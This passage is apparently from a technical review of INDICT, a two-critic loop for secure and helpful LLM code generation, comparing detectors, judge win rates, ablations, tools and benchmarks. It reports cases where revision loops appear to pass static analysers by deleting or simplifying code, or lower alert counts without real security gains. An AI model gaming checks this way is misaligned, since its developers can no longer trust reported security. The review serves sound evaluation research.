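If r and f stay constant, each one-point fall in v raises the pass rate by only r − f points. On the CVS references, r is 0.274 and f is 0.112, so the rise would be just 0.16 points. At that rate, INDICT's 13.2-point gain would require the vulnerable share to fall by 81 points from a starting value of 72%, which is impossible. The detector's error rates must therefore have been different for the models' programs than for the references. If a loop's revisions remove the patterns that the rules match but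 leave other faults in place, r falls and the score can exaggerate the loop's gain. This could happen even though the critics never received the detector's alerts, because they may recommend textbook repairs, such as replacing a weak hash function, and textbook faults are the easiest to write rules for.

Recall also depends on the sample. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a recall of 79% for the same detector against human labels, far above the 27% on the CVS references. It also cites a case in which CodeQL, another static analyser, found the targeted weakness in 18% of Copilot's programs, while human inspectors found it in 74%.

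*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with human review. It uses 1,080 programs that GPT-4o wrote and then revised after criticising its own drafts, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task targets one CWE weakness. One reviewer checked every program for that weakness, and another independently checked a tenth of them and agreed almost perfectly with the first.

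The reviewers found 61% of the programs secure. Semgrep passed a similar share, 60%, but only 65% of its verdicts on individual programs matched the reviewers'. CodeQL passed 80%, and 61% of its verdicts matched. A tool that passed every program would also have matched on 61%, the share the reviewers found secure.

Semgrep's total came out right because its missed vulnerabilities and false alarms roughly cancelled out. Its recall was 0.54 and its *precision*, the share of flagged programs that were vulnerable, was 0.52. In 1,000 such programs, it would miss about 180 of the 390 vulnerable ones and wrongly flag about 195 secure ones. (The published figures don't fit together exactly, since precision and recall imply agreement of about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL.) The reviewers looked only for each task's target weakness, so some apparent false alarms may have been real weaknesses of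 another kind.

INDICT's detector includes Semgrep rules, though not necessarily the ones that Firouzi and Ghafari tested. Their result is most relevant to claims about individual programs, because a detector can produce a realistic average without picking out the right programs. A developer needs to know whether a particular program is safe.

Besides human labels, analyser flags can be checked against security tests and live attacks, as Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) did in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks with security tests, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test, depending on the model. Semgrep and another analyser, Bandit, together flagged only about 5% of those insecure programs. In a second experiment, with web applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, attacks succeeded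 against 39% of the flagged applications and 41% of all working ones, so a flag did not help predict whether an application was open to attack.

Lunghi and colleagues also fed analyser alerts back to the model on RiskyPy, a set of tasks chosen because analysers flag their solutions. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons with the unguided model, but a separate security judge confirmed a significant gain in only two. Alerts can therefore fall without a matching improvement in security. INDICT is less exposed to this problem because it kept the detector out of the loop.

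### What a win rate leaves out

GPT-3.5 compares the two programs by reading them, without testing them. It picks a winner even when both programs crash, and usually even when both work perfectly. CommandR's 67.2% on Autocomplete means GPT-3.5 preferred its code to Llama2-7b-chat's about two times in three, but many of CommandR's programs could still be broken.

A judge might well prefer the revised ping function, for example, because it looks more professional than the draft, but a test with an IPv6 address would expose its defect. Judges can find such faults by reading carefully, but readers of code miss faults that a test would catch.

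Another difficulty is that judge models tend to favour longer answers, as Kadam (2026) notes in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies on the quality of generated code. INDICT's revisions tend to add input checks and helper functions, so they may gain from this bias even when the additions are of little use. Le and colleagues removed the prose around the code, but not the extra code.

The win rate may also count security twice. On CVS, GPT-3.5 chose the insecure reference over the secure one in only 40.8% of comparisons. The insecure programs may be worse in other ways, but the judge may also treat security as part of helpfulness. If so, a loop that only fixed weaknesses would raise both scores, and the rise in helpfulness would not be separate evidence of improvement.

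Win rates depend on the code used as the reference. CommandR with the loop scored 67.2% against a small model's code on Autocomplete and 57.1% against reference solutions on CVS, so the two scores can't show which set of programs was more helpful. INDICT's 81.4% in the comparison with other loops can't be compared with either score, because the reference there was GPT-4o-mini's own first answer.

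### Benchmarks that require code to work and be secure

Even if both measures were accurate, INDICT's separate averages wouldn't show how many programs are both safe and helpful. On Autocomplete, 87.2% of the programs passed the detector and 67.2% won their comparison. The share that did both could be as low as 54.4%, if no program failed both, or as high as 67.2%, if every program that won also passed. On Instruct, the range is 36.3% to 55.3%. Le and colleagues often summarise a system by averaging its safety and helpfulness scores, which doesn't show this share either.

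Newer benchmarks run functional tests and security tests on each program and count only the programs that pass both. BaxBench, from 2025, asks for complete web backends, the part of a website that runs on the server. It starts each server, checks that it works and then attacks it. As Kadam reports, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked. In 2026, Lunghi and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on 84 of BaxBench's Python tasks. Of the applications it wrote, 65.9% worked, but only 38.9% both worked and withstood the attacks.

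The joint score matters because a broken program is hard to attack. When Lunghi and colleagues gave the model alerts from an analyser as it wrote, the share of applications that were successfully attacked fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. But many applications had become unreachable, and the share that was both working and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Under a detector score alone, this change would have counted as an improvement.

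Security tests also have gaps, since they cover only the attacks that someone thought to include. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) uses language models to write new tests and attacks for the BaxBench scenarios, and its attacks flag more than twice as many solutions as the original ones do. A manual audit found only one of its 71 security tests unsound. Passing a security test is therefore better evidence of security than passing a detector, but the pass rate is only an upper limit on the share of solutions that are secure.

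Current models still have a large gap between working code and secure code. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven families on CWEval, a set of 119 small tasks that involve a security risk without mentioning it. Each model attempted each task 100 times, for a total of 380,800 programs. In every family, the newest models wrote code that was both functional and secure more often than the oldest models did, but no family closed the gap.

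The gap is wider on larger projects. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, a coding agent has to rewrite a function, a file or a larger part of a project from a description that never mentions security. The agent can build and run the project but can't see the grading tests. One scenario comes from a command injection, the same weakness as in the ping function. Six leading agents wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure in only 25.1%.

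Many of the tests in Wu and colleagues' source collection inspected the program's text, so a solution could sometimes pass by adding the right comment. They replaced these with tests that attack the running program. As a control, they pasted the lines of the correct repair into the vulnerable code as comments and required that the result fail the security test. They rank agents by the joint score because a program that does nothing passes every security test. The 25.1% isn't an estimate for everyday programming, because they chose difficult cases from code with known vulnerabilities.

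These benchmarks also allow better tests of methods such as INDICT. Kadam compared 66 published techniques for improving generated code on one model, Gemma 4 31B. The security techniques reduced detector hits far more often than they raised the share of code that was both functional and secure. INDICT's published security gains are also reductions in detector hits.

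## What changes when a critic is removed or merged

INDICT combines two critics, a summariser, external tools and two review stages, so the gains of the full system don't show how much each critic contributes. Le and colleagues ran two ablations to test this. With CommandR they removed critics and stages, and with GPT-4o-mini they merged the two critics into one.

### Removing a critic or a stage

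The CommandR ablation compares ten versions of the system, all without external tools, on a random fifth of the CyberSecEval tasks. The safety score covers code security and answers to cyberattack requests. Helpfulness is the share of outputs that GPT-3.5 preferred to CommandR's unreviewed answer, so the version without critics scores 50% by definition.

| Critics | Stage of review | Safety (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
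|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.0 | 50.0 |
| Safety | Before execution | 76.6 | 51.4 |
| Helpfulness | Before execution | 66.0 | 62.1 |
| Both | Before execution | 78.1 | 59.8 |
| Safety | After execution | 72.7 | 55.3 |
| Helpfulness | After execution | 70.5 | 59.8 |
| Both | After execution | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| Safety | Both stages | 73.6 | 61.4 |
| Helpfulness | Both stages | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| Both | Both stages | 81.8 | 68.9 |

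Before execution, each critic mainly improved the measure it was named for. The safety critic raised safety by 13.6 points and helpfulness by 1.4, while the helpfulness critic raised safety by 3.0 points and helpfulness by 12.1. Using both critics kept most of both gains.

The two critics had more similar effects when they reviewed code after execution. The safety critic raised safety by 9.7 points and helpfulness by 5.3, while the helpfulness critic raised safety by 7.5 and helpfulness by 9.8. One likely reason is that both critics now have the same error message in their prompts. If the ping function crashes on an empty host name, a safety critic can report the crash as a risk and a helpfulness critic can report it as an unhandled input, but the actor makes the same repair either way. With reviews at both stages, the safety critic on its own raised helpfulness slightly more than safety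 (11.4 points compared with 10.6).

When the critics worked as a pair, safety depended mostly on the preemptive review, before execution, and helpfulness on the post-hoc review, after it. The pair used only post-hoc had the best helpfulness score in the table, 72.0%, but its safety score was no better than a single post-hoc critic's. Adding the preemptive stage raised safety by 10.5 points and lowered helpfulness by 3.1. Adding the post-hoc stage to a preemptive-only pair raised safety by 3.7 points and helpfulness by 9.1.

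The table scores only the final output, so it doesn't show how many dangerous drafts the preemptive stage caught before they ran.

Some scores fell when a critic working alone reviewed at both stages instead of one. The safety critic scored 76.6% for safety when it reviewed only before execution, but 73.6% when it reviewed at both stages. The helpfulness critic scored 70.5% for helpfulness when it reviewed only after execution, but 66.8% at both stages. There is no obvious reason for an extra review to make the code less safe, and on a sample this size a gap of three or four points could easily be chance. The 3.1-point drop in helpfulness that the preemptive stage seemed to cause could also be chance, but the 10.5-point gain in safety is unlikely to be.

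The versions also differ in how much computation they use. A second critic adds model calls, and a second stage gives the actor another chance to rewrite the program. None of the ten rows shows results for CommandR with the same number of attempts but no critic.

### What the ablation can't separate

A single safety score can't show whether the critics made the code more secure or made CommandR refuse more attack requests. Pooled across all coding tasks and attack requests in the full benchmark, CommandR's safety score rises from 62.2% without the loop to 81.8% with it, almost exactly matching the first and last scores in the ablation. Attack requests are only a fifth of those tasks but account for about 11 of the nearly 20 points gained. If the ablation pooled its tasks in the same way, more than half of its safety gain probably came from harmless answers to attack requests. The benchmark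 runs also used tools, however, so the match may be a coincidence.

The preemptive stage's 10.5-point benefit could in principle come entirely from harmless answers to attack requests, with no improvement in code security. In the pooled sample of 966 tasks, 10.5 points is about 101 outputs, which is fewer than the 200 attack requests in the sample.

Le and colleagues also don't specify which tasks the helpfulness score covers in the ablation. In the main experiments, they scored helpfulness on coding tasks but not on attack requests. If they included the attack requests in the ablation, GPT-3.5 might have preferred CommandR's original answer, which complied, to a refusal. Better refusals would then lower the helpfulness score. The 3.1 points lost with the preemptive stage are about 30 outputs, so refusing 15% more of the attack requests could explain the whole loss.

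The scores also can't be compared with those in INDICT's tool ablation, which may weight the tasks differently. In that ablation, CommandR with both critics and no tools scores 76.8% for safety and 59.2% for helpfulness. The last row above appears to be the same system, based on the paper's description, but scores 81.8% and 68.9%.

Weighting is a less convincing explanation for the 9.7-point gap in helpfulness, since both ablations fix the version without critics at 50%. Perhaps the ablations used different stages or different numbers of rounds. But if the gap is variation between runs, most of the helpfulness differences among the ten versions are too small to interpret.

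### Merging the two critics

The GPT-4o-mini ablation tests INDICT's central design choice more directly. One version replaces the two critics with a single critic responsible for both safety and helpfulness. Another keeps both critics but removes the summariser, so the actor receives the full dialogue. (Two further versions change how the critics search for information.)

The table compares these versions with three older loops, which Le and colleagues ran with the same model. Reflexion uses written notes on failed attempts. In self-repair, a model explains what is wrong with its program and then fixes it. In CAMEL, several agents work on the task in conversation. A plus sign marks a version with added instructions to consider both security and helpfulness. The last column gives each method's safety improvement over direct generation as a share of INDICT's.

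| Method | Safety (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Share of INDICT's safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 78.2 | 50.0 | – |
| INDICT, full | 90.9 | 81.4 | 100% |
| INDICT, one critic for both aims | 87.3 | 76.4 | 72% |
| INDICT, no summary | 87.9 | 72.2 | 76% |
| Reflexion | 83.3 | 68.5 | 40% |
| Reflexion+ | 86.9 | 69.6 | 69% |
| Self-repair | 83.7 | 69.6 | 43% |
| Self-repair+ | 86.6 | 70.9 | 66% |
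| CAMEL | 81.6 | 63.7 | 27% |
| CAMEL+ | 82.6 | 70.2 | 35% |

Merging the critics lowered safety by 3.6 points and helpfulness by 5.0. Both losses are a little over two standard errors, so the second critic probably helps. But the merged critic achieved 72% of the safety gain and 84% of the helpfulness gain with fewer model calls.

Removing the summary reduced helpfulness by 9.2 points, nearly twice as much as merging the critics did. Le and colleagues suggest that the actor missed some of the feedback in the much longer dialogue. For helpfulness, summarizing the feedback seems to have mattered more than having two separate critics.

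Self-repair+ came close to Reflexion+ and the merged critic, so an ordinary loop told to check security would probably achieve about two thirds of the safety improvement on this test. CAMEL+ is an exception, at 35%. The original Reflexion and self-repair reached about 40% even without added security instructions. General revision may remove some weaknesses, for example when the actor adds a missing input check, or it may give the model another chance to refuse an attack request.

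The pattern can be very different on other tasks. In *SCOPE*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to list what a program should do, where the draft falls short and which unusual inputs it should handle. They measured only whether the code passed its tests. On LiveCodeBench V6, a set of programming problems, the code model solved 20.6% alone, 36.6% with Reflexion and 39.4% with the specialised critic, so Reflexion achieved 85% of the specialised critic's gain. On BigCodeBench Hard, the corresponding scores were 34.5%, 36.5% and 42.6%, and Reflexion achieved only about a quarter of that gain.

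INDICT doesn't test its two critics without access to each other's reviews, so the benefit of the second critic could come entirely from having two separate reviews rather than from the dialogue. It also doesn't report GPT-4o-mini's score when the original prompt asks for secure code and there is no critic.

*SCGAgent* (Saul, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a one-sentence reminder asking for secure code without vulnerabilities. On the 31 C tasks in *CWEval* (2025), a set of small, security-sensitive tasks, the reminder raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by 7.4 percentage points for o4-mini and 7.7 for DeepSeek-R1, but by only 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. For some models, one extra sentence in the first prompt may therefore provide part of a security critic's apparent benefit.

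### INDICT with functional tests

Neither of INDICT's ablations tested whether the code worked. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MACGen*, comparing code generated with and without INDICT, which they used as a baseline for their own system. They ran INDICT for up to three rounds on all 119 CWEval tasks and on BaxBench's web backends. The table shows some of their results as percentages, first without INDICT and then with it.

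| Benchmark | Model | Working code | Working and secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | GPT-4o | 80.7 → 62.2 | 50.4 → 56.3 |
| CWEval | GPT-4o-mini | 76.5 → 56.3 | 46.2 → 48.7 |
| CWEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9 → 79.0 | 51.3 → 64.7 |
| BaxBench | GPT-4o | 45.7 → 49.7 | 21.2 → 30.4 |
| BaxBench | GPT-4o-mini | 27.6 → 32.1 | 10.8 → 18.4 |
| BaxBench | GPT-5.1 | 45.2 → 66.1 | 35.7 → 48.5 |
| BaxBench | Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.2 → 79.3 | 42.4 → 59.7 |

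On CWEval, INDICT broke many working programs. With GPT-4o, the share of compilable programs that were secure rose from 53.9% to 75.4%, but 22 fewer tasks had working code. The number of programs that were both working and secure rose by only seven. With GPT-4o-mini it rose by three, although the same model and loop had won 81.4% of the comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 on Le and colleagues' tasks.

Part of the loss may come from strict tests. Yu and colleagues found a case in which their system failed because it hashed passwords with bcrypt, a respected method, and the benchmark accepted only certain alternatives. INDICT's change from MD5 to SHA-256 in the Gravatar task could fail a test in the same way. But a program that ignores a required format can also fail in real use.

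*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) tested existing defences and found signs that iterative security repair passed static analysis by removing or simplifying code, which usually broke the program. INDICT's critics had less opportunity to do this because they never received the detector's alerts.

On BaxBench, by contrast, INDICT increased the share of working code for all four models. A plausible explanation is that the models solved most CWEval tasks at the first attempt, so the critics had more working code to break than faulty code to repair. BaxBench tasks require complete backends, which fail more often, so there are more real faults to find. The gains were largest with the two newest models, which may also give or follow advice better.

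### Reviewers that catch the same faults

MACGen divides the work among four agents. A planner writes a short plan of what the program should do, and a code generator turns it into a draft. A security advisor then looks for likely CWE weaknesses in the task, plan and draft, retrieves advice from a library of coding standards, and turns that advice into guidelines for this program. The generator rewrites the code, and a reviewer separately checks whether it works and whether it is secure. The generator can revise the code twice after the review.

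Yu and colleagues tested every combination of planner, advisor and reviewer with GPT-4o on CWEval. In INDICT's terms, the advisor resembles a preemptive safety critic, and the reviewer resembles a merged critic that makes one pass for each aim. The security column counts only programs that compiled.

| Agents besides the code generator | Working (%) | Secure (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 53.9 | 50.4 |
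| Planner | 84.9 | 57.8 | 54.6 |
| Reviewer | 80.7 | 71.2 | 62.2 |
| Planner, reviewer | 84.9 | 71.6 | 65.6 |
| Advisor | 74.0 | 77.1 | 66.4 |
| Advisor, reviewer | 74.8 | 77.8 | 66.4 |
| Planner, advisor | 79.0 | 77.6 | 68.1 |
| Planner, advisor, reviewer | 79.8 | 79.3 | 70.6 |

The reviewer's value depends heavily on which other agents are present. It raised the joint score by 11.8 points, or 14 tasks, when added to the code generator alone. It raised the score by 2.5 points, or three tasks, when added to the planner and advisor, and a difference that small could easily be chance. It made no difference to the joint score when added to the advisor alone. The advisor had presumably already dealt with most of the security faults that the reviewer would have caught.

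INDICT's ablation with GPT-4o-mini only removes parts from a finished system. In such an ablation, removing one of two overlapping critics lowers performance only slightly, even if either would be valuable alone. The small loss from merging INDICT's critics shows that the second critic adds little to the rest of that system, but either critic might still matter in a simpler one.

Overlap is smaller when the checkers look for different things. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) combined checkers for different kinds of bugs, including a correctness critic and a security auditor. Each added checker helped, although the gains shrank from 14.9 points to 13.5 and then 11.2. The system only decides whether to accept a program, so its results don't measure the harm bad advice can do during a revision.

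### Security advice without a functional check

In MACGen's ablation, the advisor alone made the code much more secure but reduced the share of working programs from 80.7% to 74.0%, a drawback it shared with INDICT on CWEval. The planner recovered most of that loss, while adding the reviewer recovered only one task.

The advisor also checks its guidelines against the functional requirements and resolves any conflicts before the generator receives them. Without this step, the joint score fell from 70.6% to 62.2% with GPT-4o and from 66.4% to 54.6% with GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o score is lower than the 65.6% that the system scored with no advisor. The difference is only four tasks, but it suggests that unchecked security advice can be worse than no advice.

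SCGAgent uses unit tests as the helpfulness critic. The model writes these tests for its own code. If one fails, the model decides whether the code or the test is wrong, then rewrites the code or replaces the tests. The model also predicts which CWE weaknesses are likely, retrieves hand-written guidelines for avoiding them and applies them one at a time.

Saul and colleagues illustrate this with a function that adds a user ID to a web address. The first draft worked but accepted any ID, so an attacker could redirect the request. A guideline to treat all input as malicious led the model to allow only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. The function was then secure but failed some tests, so the model also allowed full stops, tildes and at-signs. The final version worked and was secure. The stricter rule was an overcorrection like the ping function's ban on IPv6 addresses, except that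 here a test exposed it.

The ablation used Sonnet 3.7 on the 31 C tasks.

| Version | Working (%) | Working and secure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No security guidance | 87.1 | 60.6 |
| Description of the likely weaknesses | 87.1 | 59.1 |
| Guidelines, no tests | 80.6 | 69.9 |
| Guidelines, tests that can change only the code | 72.0 | 63.4 |
| Guidelines, tests that can change the code or be replaced | 85.2 | 75.5 |

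Naming the likely weaknesses had no effect, but giving concrete instructions for avoiding them raised the joint score by 9.3 points and somewhat lowered the function score. Adding tests lowered both scores unless the model could also replace them, because many of the tests were wrong and the model changed good code to pass them. The differences between neighbouring versions are uncertain because there were so few tasks, but the result for tests is consistent with Reflexion's poor performance on MBPP, where its self-written tests were also unreliable.

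The full agent didn't help every model. Its joint score was 7.8 points lower than the one-sentence security reminder's with GPT-4o and 5.1 points lower with o4-mini. Saul and colleagues attribute this partly to worse tests, since both models' tests accepted broken code about twice as often as Sonnet 3.7's.

### Whether critics should read each other's reviews

INDICT's critics are meant to benefit from each other's comments, but Yu and colleagues argue that these comments can pull a critic away from its role. In their example, a C program calls `realpath`, which finds a file's full path, on a destination that doesn't exist yet. The call returns an empty result, so the program can't work. The functionality critic had the security critic's comments in its prompt, and it also wrote about security and missed the fault. Yu and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

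In another version of MACGen, the planner, advisor and generator pass on everything they have written, including intermediate reasoning, and the reviewer makes its functional and security checks in one continuous session. The normal system passes on only finished documents, such as the plan and the guidelines, and keeps the reviewer's two checks separate. The table gives the percentage of programs that both worked and were secure.

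| Benchmark | Model | Direct prompting | Shared context | Separate context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | GPT-4o | 50.4 | 68.9 | 70.6 |
| CWEval | GPT-4o-mini | 46.2 | 46.2 | 66.4 |
| BaxBench | GPT-4o | 21.2 | 22.5 | 31.1 |
| BaxBench | GPT-4o-mini | 10.8 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

Separate context did better than shared context in all four cases, though by only two tasks for GPT-4o on CWEval. With GPT-4o-mini on CWEval, sharing all context removed the benefit of the extra agents. This agrees with INDICT's result for the same model, which did worse when it received the full dialogue without a summary.

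The shared version of MACGen changes several things at once, so its results don't separate the damage caused by critics reading each other's comments from the damage caused by longer prompts. INDICT's results on BaxBench point to prompt length, because its critics also read each other's reviews, yet with GPT-4o it scored 30.4%, well above the shared version of MACGen and within three tasks of the normal one. INDICT's dialogue uses much more computation than MACGen. On 25 Python tasks from CWEval, it used 1.41 million tokens, compared with 221,000 for MACGen, and took an average of 213 seconds per task instead of 28.

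## What external tools add

INDICT's critic ablation left out external tools, so the critics could draw only on CommandR's training and any execution results. In the full system, each critic can also look up information and, after the program has run, test small pieces of code. Le and colleagues added tools because language models sometimes invent facts. Invented facts are a particular problem in a critic because the actor is supposed to follow its advice.

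### From a thought to a query

A critic with tools writes its review in three steps. For the safety critic in exchange r, they are:

```
(6)  w_s,r[t] ~ p_σ( · | w_s,r[<t], x, y, P_s, S_r-1 )    thought
(7)  q_s,r    ~ p_σ( · | y, P_s, w_s,r )                  query
(8)  o_s,r    = g( q_s,r )                                observation
```

The critic first writes a *thought*, w, the short review that a critic without tools would produce. It then turns the thought into a query, q, which is text with or without a code snippet. The function g sends the query to a tool and returns the *observation*, o, such as a search result. The helpfulness critic follows the same steps with its own prompt.

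The summariser receives each thought with its observation attached. Le and colleagues expect critics to improve their critiques with the facts they find, but the equations include no step in which the critic rewrites its thought after receiving the observation. If a search result contradicts the thought, the summariser may have to detect the conflict without the code in its prompt.

The query prompt requires a keyword or question that would support the analysis or fill a gap in it. A separate prompt requires the snippet to be a few lines long and not to depend on the operating system, a database, a repository or a custom library. The snippet can include print and assert statements, so it can serve as a small test.

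Le and colleagues define two kinds of query. A *code search* looks up text, with or without a code snippet, and the critics can use it before the program runs. A *code review* runs the snippet in a code interpreter and adds the result, such as an error message, to the query. It is available only in the post-hoc stage.

Suppose the helpfulness critic suspects that the host-name pattern in the repaired ping function is too strict. In a code review, it could ask how to validate an IPv6 address in Python and add this snippet:

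```python
import re
HOST = re.compile(r"[A-Za-z0-9][A-Za-z0-9.-]*")
assert HOST.fullmatch("2001:db8::1")
```

The last line fails, which confirms the suspicion, and the search might return Python's `ipaddress` module as a fix. The safety critic couldn't confirm the original command injection this way and could only look up the weakness, because a snippet that starts a shell depends on the operating system.

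### One of the four tools is a language model

The critics can use web search, Wikipedia, a code interpreter and GPT-3.5. The web search uses Yahoo and collects snippets such as result titles and descriptions, so a critic seems to get a few lines about each page instead of the page itself.

Among INDICT's tools, search results come from documents that someone can check, and the interpreter's error messages come from running code. GPT-3.5's answers are another model's judgement, and they can contain the same kind of invented facts that the tools are supposed to guard against. Le and colleagues don't report how often the critics used each tool or how much each one contributed.

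GPT-3.5 also wasn't clearly better at security than the models it advised. On the Instruct tasks, the detector passed 61.1% of GPT-3.5's programs, compared with 68.2% of CommandR's and 64.9% and 62.5% of those written by two versions of CodeLlama, Meta's family of code models. These scores give no reason to treat GPT-3.5 as an expert, though a model can still give good answers about weaknesses it fails to avoid in its own code.

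### How much the tools changed the results

Le and colleagues tested the critics with and without tools on CommandR and three sizes of CodeLlama, using the same kind of 20% sample as in the critic ablation. The table gives scores in percent and model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Safety, no tools | Safety, tools | Change | Helpfulness, no tools | Helpfulness, tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
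| CodeLlama 7B | 64.9 | 65.3 | +0.4 | 61.4 | 62.1 | +0.7 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 78.0 | 78.8 | +0.8 | 59.0 | 60.3 | +1.3 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 68.8 | 73.8 | +5.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | −0.3 |
| CommandR | 76.8 | 78.3 | +1.5 | 59.2 | 60.7 | +1.5 |

Le and colleagues conclude that tools improve safety more than helpfulness, but this depends on the 34B model. Across all four models, the average gain is 1.9 points for safety and 0.8 for helpfulness. Without the 34B model, the averages are 0.9 and 1.2, so helpfulness improves slightly more.

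Seven of the eight changes are also too small to distinguish from chance, because they are smaller than one standard error. The standard error of the difference between two safety scores on this sample is about 2.1 to 2.6 points, depending on how Le and colleagues weighted coding tasks and attack requests, and it is similar for helpfulness.

The exception, the 5.0-point safety gain, is 1.9 to 2.4 standard errors. With four models, chance alone would produce at least one safety change that large between one time in 16 and one time in five. The evidence that tools improve safety more than helpfulness is even weaker, because it compares two uncertain changes. For the 34B model, safety gained 5.3 points more than helpfulness, but the standard error of that difference is more than three points.

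The tools may still help a little, since most of the table is consistent with a true gain of two or three points. But they added much less than the critics, which had raised safety by 9 to 23 points and helpfulness by 9 to 13 without tools. Even CommandR, which Cohere had tuned to use tools, gained only 1.5 points on each measure when given them.

In the CRITIC experiments, too, the interpreter added little to ChatGPT's programs, while search helped more with factual questions. On mathematics questions about tables, Gou and colleagues found that ChatGPT's score rose from 75.0% to 87.0% when it revised its programs without an interpreter and to 89.0% with one. Search can add more to factual answers because a model may already know most common programming advice but not the answer to an obscure factual question.

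### Why the wording of the query matters

In INDICT, the critic writes a new query for each draft. Le and colleagues compared this with two simpler designs, using GPT-4o-mini. The full system scored 90.9% for safety and 81.4% for helpfulness. The first simpler design retrieves information with the original task description and gives it to the critic. It scored 87.9% and 74.4%. The second sends web search or Wikipedia a fixed question about what is wrong with the solution's security or functionality, and uses the search output itself as the critique. It scored 85.5% and 72.7%.

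The first design's 3.0-point safety loss could be due to chance, but the other three losses are at least three standard errors. Le and colleagues found that the simpler queries were often too vague to return meaningful information. The fixed question gives a search engine no way to identify the solution it refers to, and it doesn't include a language, function or suspected fault. A query based on the task description is more specific, but it stays the same whatever the draft contains. For the ping function, it would probably return tutorials on sending a ping. A critic that detects `shell=True` can search for the risks of that setting.

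In Gou and colleagues' experiments, too, searching to check a draft worked better than searching while working out the answer. ChatGPT scored 8.2 points higher on average over three sets of factual questions with CRITIC than with ReAct, which alternates reasoning with searches before it answers. The two methods also differ in other ways, since CRITIC starts from an answer based on the model's own knowledge.

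The fixed question produced poor queries and no model wrote a critique, yet this design still achieved 57% of INDICT's safety gain over GPT-4o-mini alone and 72% of its helpfulness gain. Much of the gain may therefore come from giving the actor another attempt. These results show that specific queries work better than vague ones, but they don't show that GPT-4o-mini needed a search at all, because Le and colleagues didn't test its critics without tools.

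### Static analysers as a source of feedback

A static analyser, which reports a suspected weakness and its line number, seems to be the most useful tool for a safety critic. Le and colleagues left analysers out of INDICT because they were already using one to score the code, but they recommend adding them in practice. The small gains INDICT got from tools may therefore understate how much the right tool could improve security.

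Analysers are usually run on finished code to guide repairs. FDSP, the method in *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (2023), uses Bandit, an analyser for Python. Bandit turns the program into a tree of its parts, checks each part for known problems and writes a report. The model uses the report to propose several fixes and tries them until Bandit raises no more alerts.

*Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) uses two Python analysers, Bandit for security and Pylint for readability and reliability, and puts each alert into the prompt next to the line of code it refers to. Serious security alerts get up to ten times the weight of a style alert, so the model usually receives them first. The loop keeps a revision only if it lowers the weighted total of alerts without failing tests that the previous version passed.

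An example from Blyth and colleagues shows why the tests matter. GPT-4o wrote a function that counts the rows of a database table, and the function built its query by inserting the table's name into a string. Bandit flagged this as a possible SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into the input. GPT-4o then changed the query to `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?` and passed the name separately. Blyth and colleagues count this alert as resolved, but the new query would always fail with a syntax error, because the function uses SQLite, which accepts a placeholder for a value but not for a table name.

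Lunghi and colleagues tested a different approach, which they call *Steering*. It gives the model the alert while it is still writing the program:

1. Each time the model finishes a line, the system runs the analyser Semgrep, as long as the partial program is valid Python.
2. If Semgrep raises an alert, the system stops the model and deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
3. The system adds the alert to the end of the user's message, with the CWE number and a recommended repair.
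4. The model continues from the last remaining line. If the same alert returns, the model starts the program again from the beginning.

The system allows at most five of these interruptions per program. In the ping example, it would delete the `shell=True` line as soon as the model completed it, before the model could write code that depended on that line.

A variant called *Comment* inserts the analyser's message into the code as a comment stating that the next lines will avoid the issue. It doesn't include a recommended repair.

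### What analyser feedback achieved

Lunghi and colleagues chose three benchmarks according to how well static analysers' alerts match real weaknesses and the task's requirements. They call this the *static-analysis alignment spectrum*. RiskyPy is the most favourable, because analysers flag most solutions to its tasks. On SecEvalPlus, analysers raise few alerts, so the model gets little feedback. On BaxBench, the most common alert contradicts the task.

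The table shows DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's results on RiskyPy's 73 tasks, averaged over three runs. A judge model decided whether each program worked and whether it was secure. The alerts come from Semgrep and Bandit. The last column gives output tokens as a multiple of the number used without feedback.

| Method | Working (%) | Working and secure (%) | Working and free of alerts (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
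| No feedback | 96.3 | 52.5 | 10.0 | 1.0× |
| Self-Refine, no analyser | 89.5 | 63.5 | 26.5 | 18.3× |
| FDSP with Bandit | 77.6 | 66.2 | 53.9 | 9.8× |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 71.7 | 61.6 | 58.4 | 8.5× |
| Comment | 81.3 | 45.7 | 22.4 | 1.9× |
| Steering | 82.2 | 64.4 | 57.1 | 1.7× |

Steering raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%, a statistically significant gain. It also broke some programs, lowering the share that worked by 14 points. Repair with FDSP and Bandit produced a slightly higher share of programs that were both working and secure, but it broke more programs and used almost six times as many tokens as Steering.

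Self-Refine, which uses no analyser, came within a percentage point of Steering, or about two programs out of 219. The analyser's alerts therefore may not have been necessary for most of the security gain. Their clearest benefit was lower token use. Steering was still slow because it runs Semgrep after every line and restarts the model. It took 9.6 times as long as writing the program without feedback, compared with 8.0 times for FDSP with Bandit and 18.0 times for Self-Refine.

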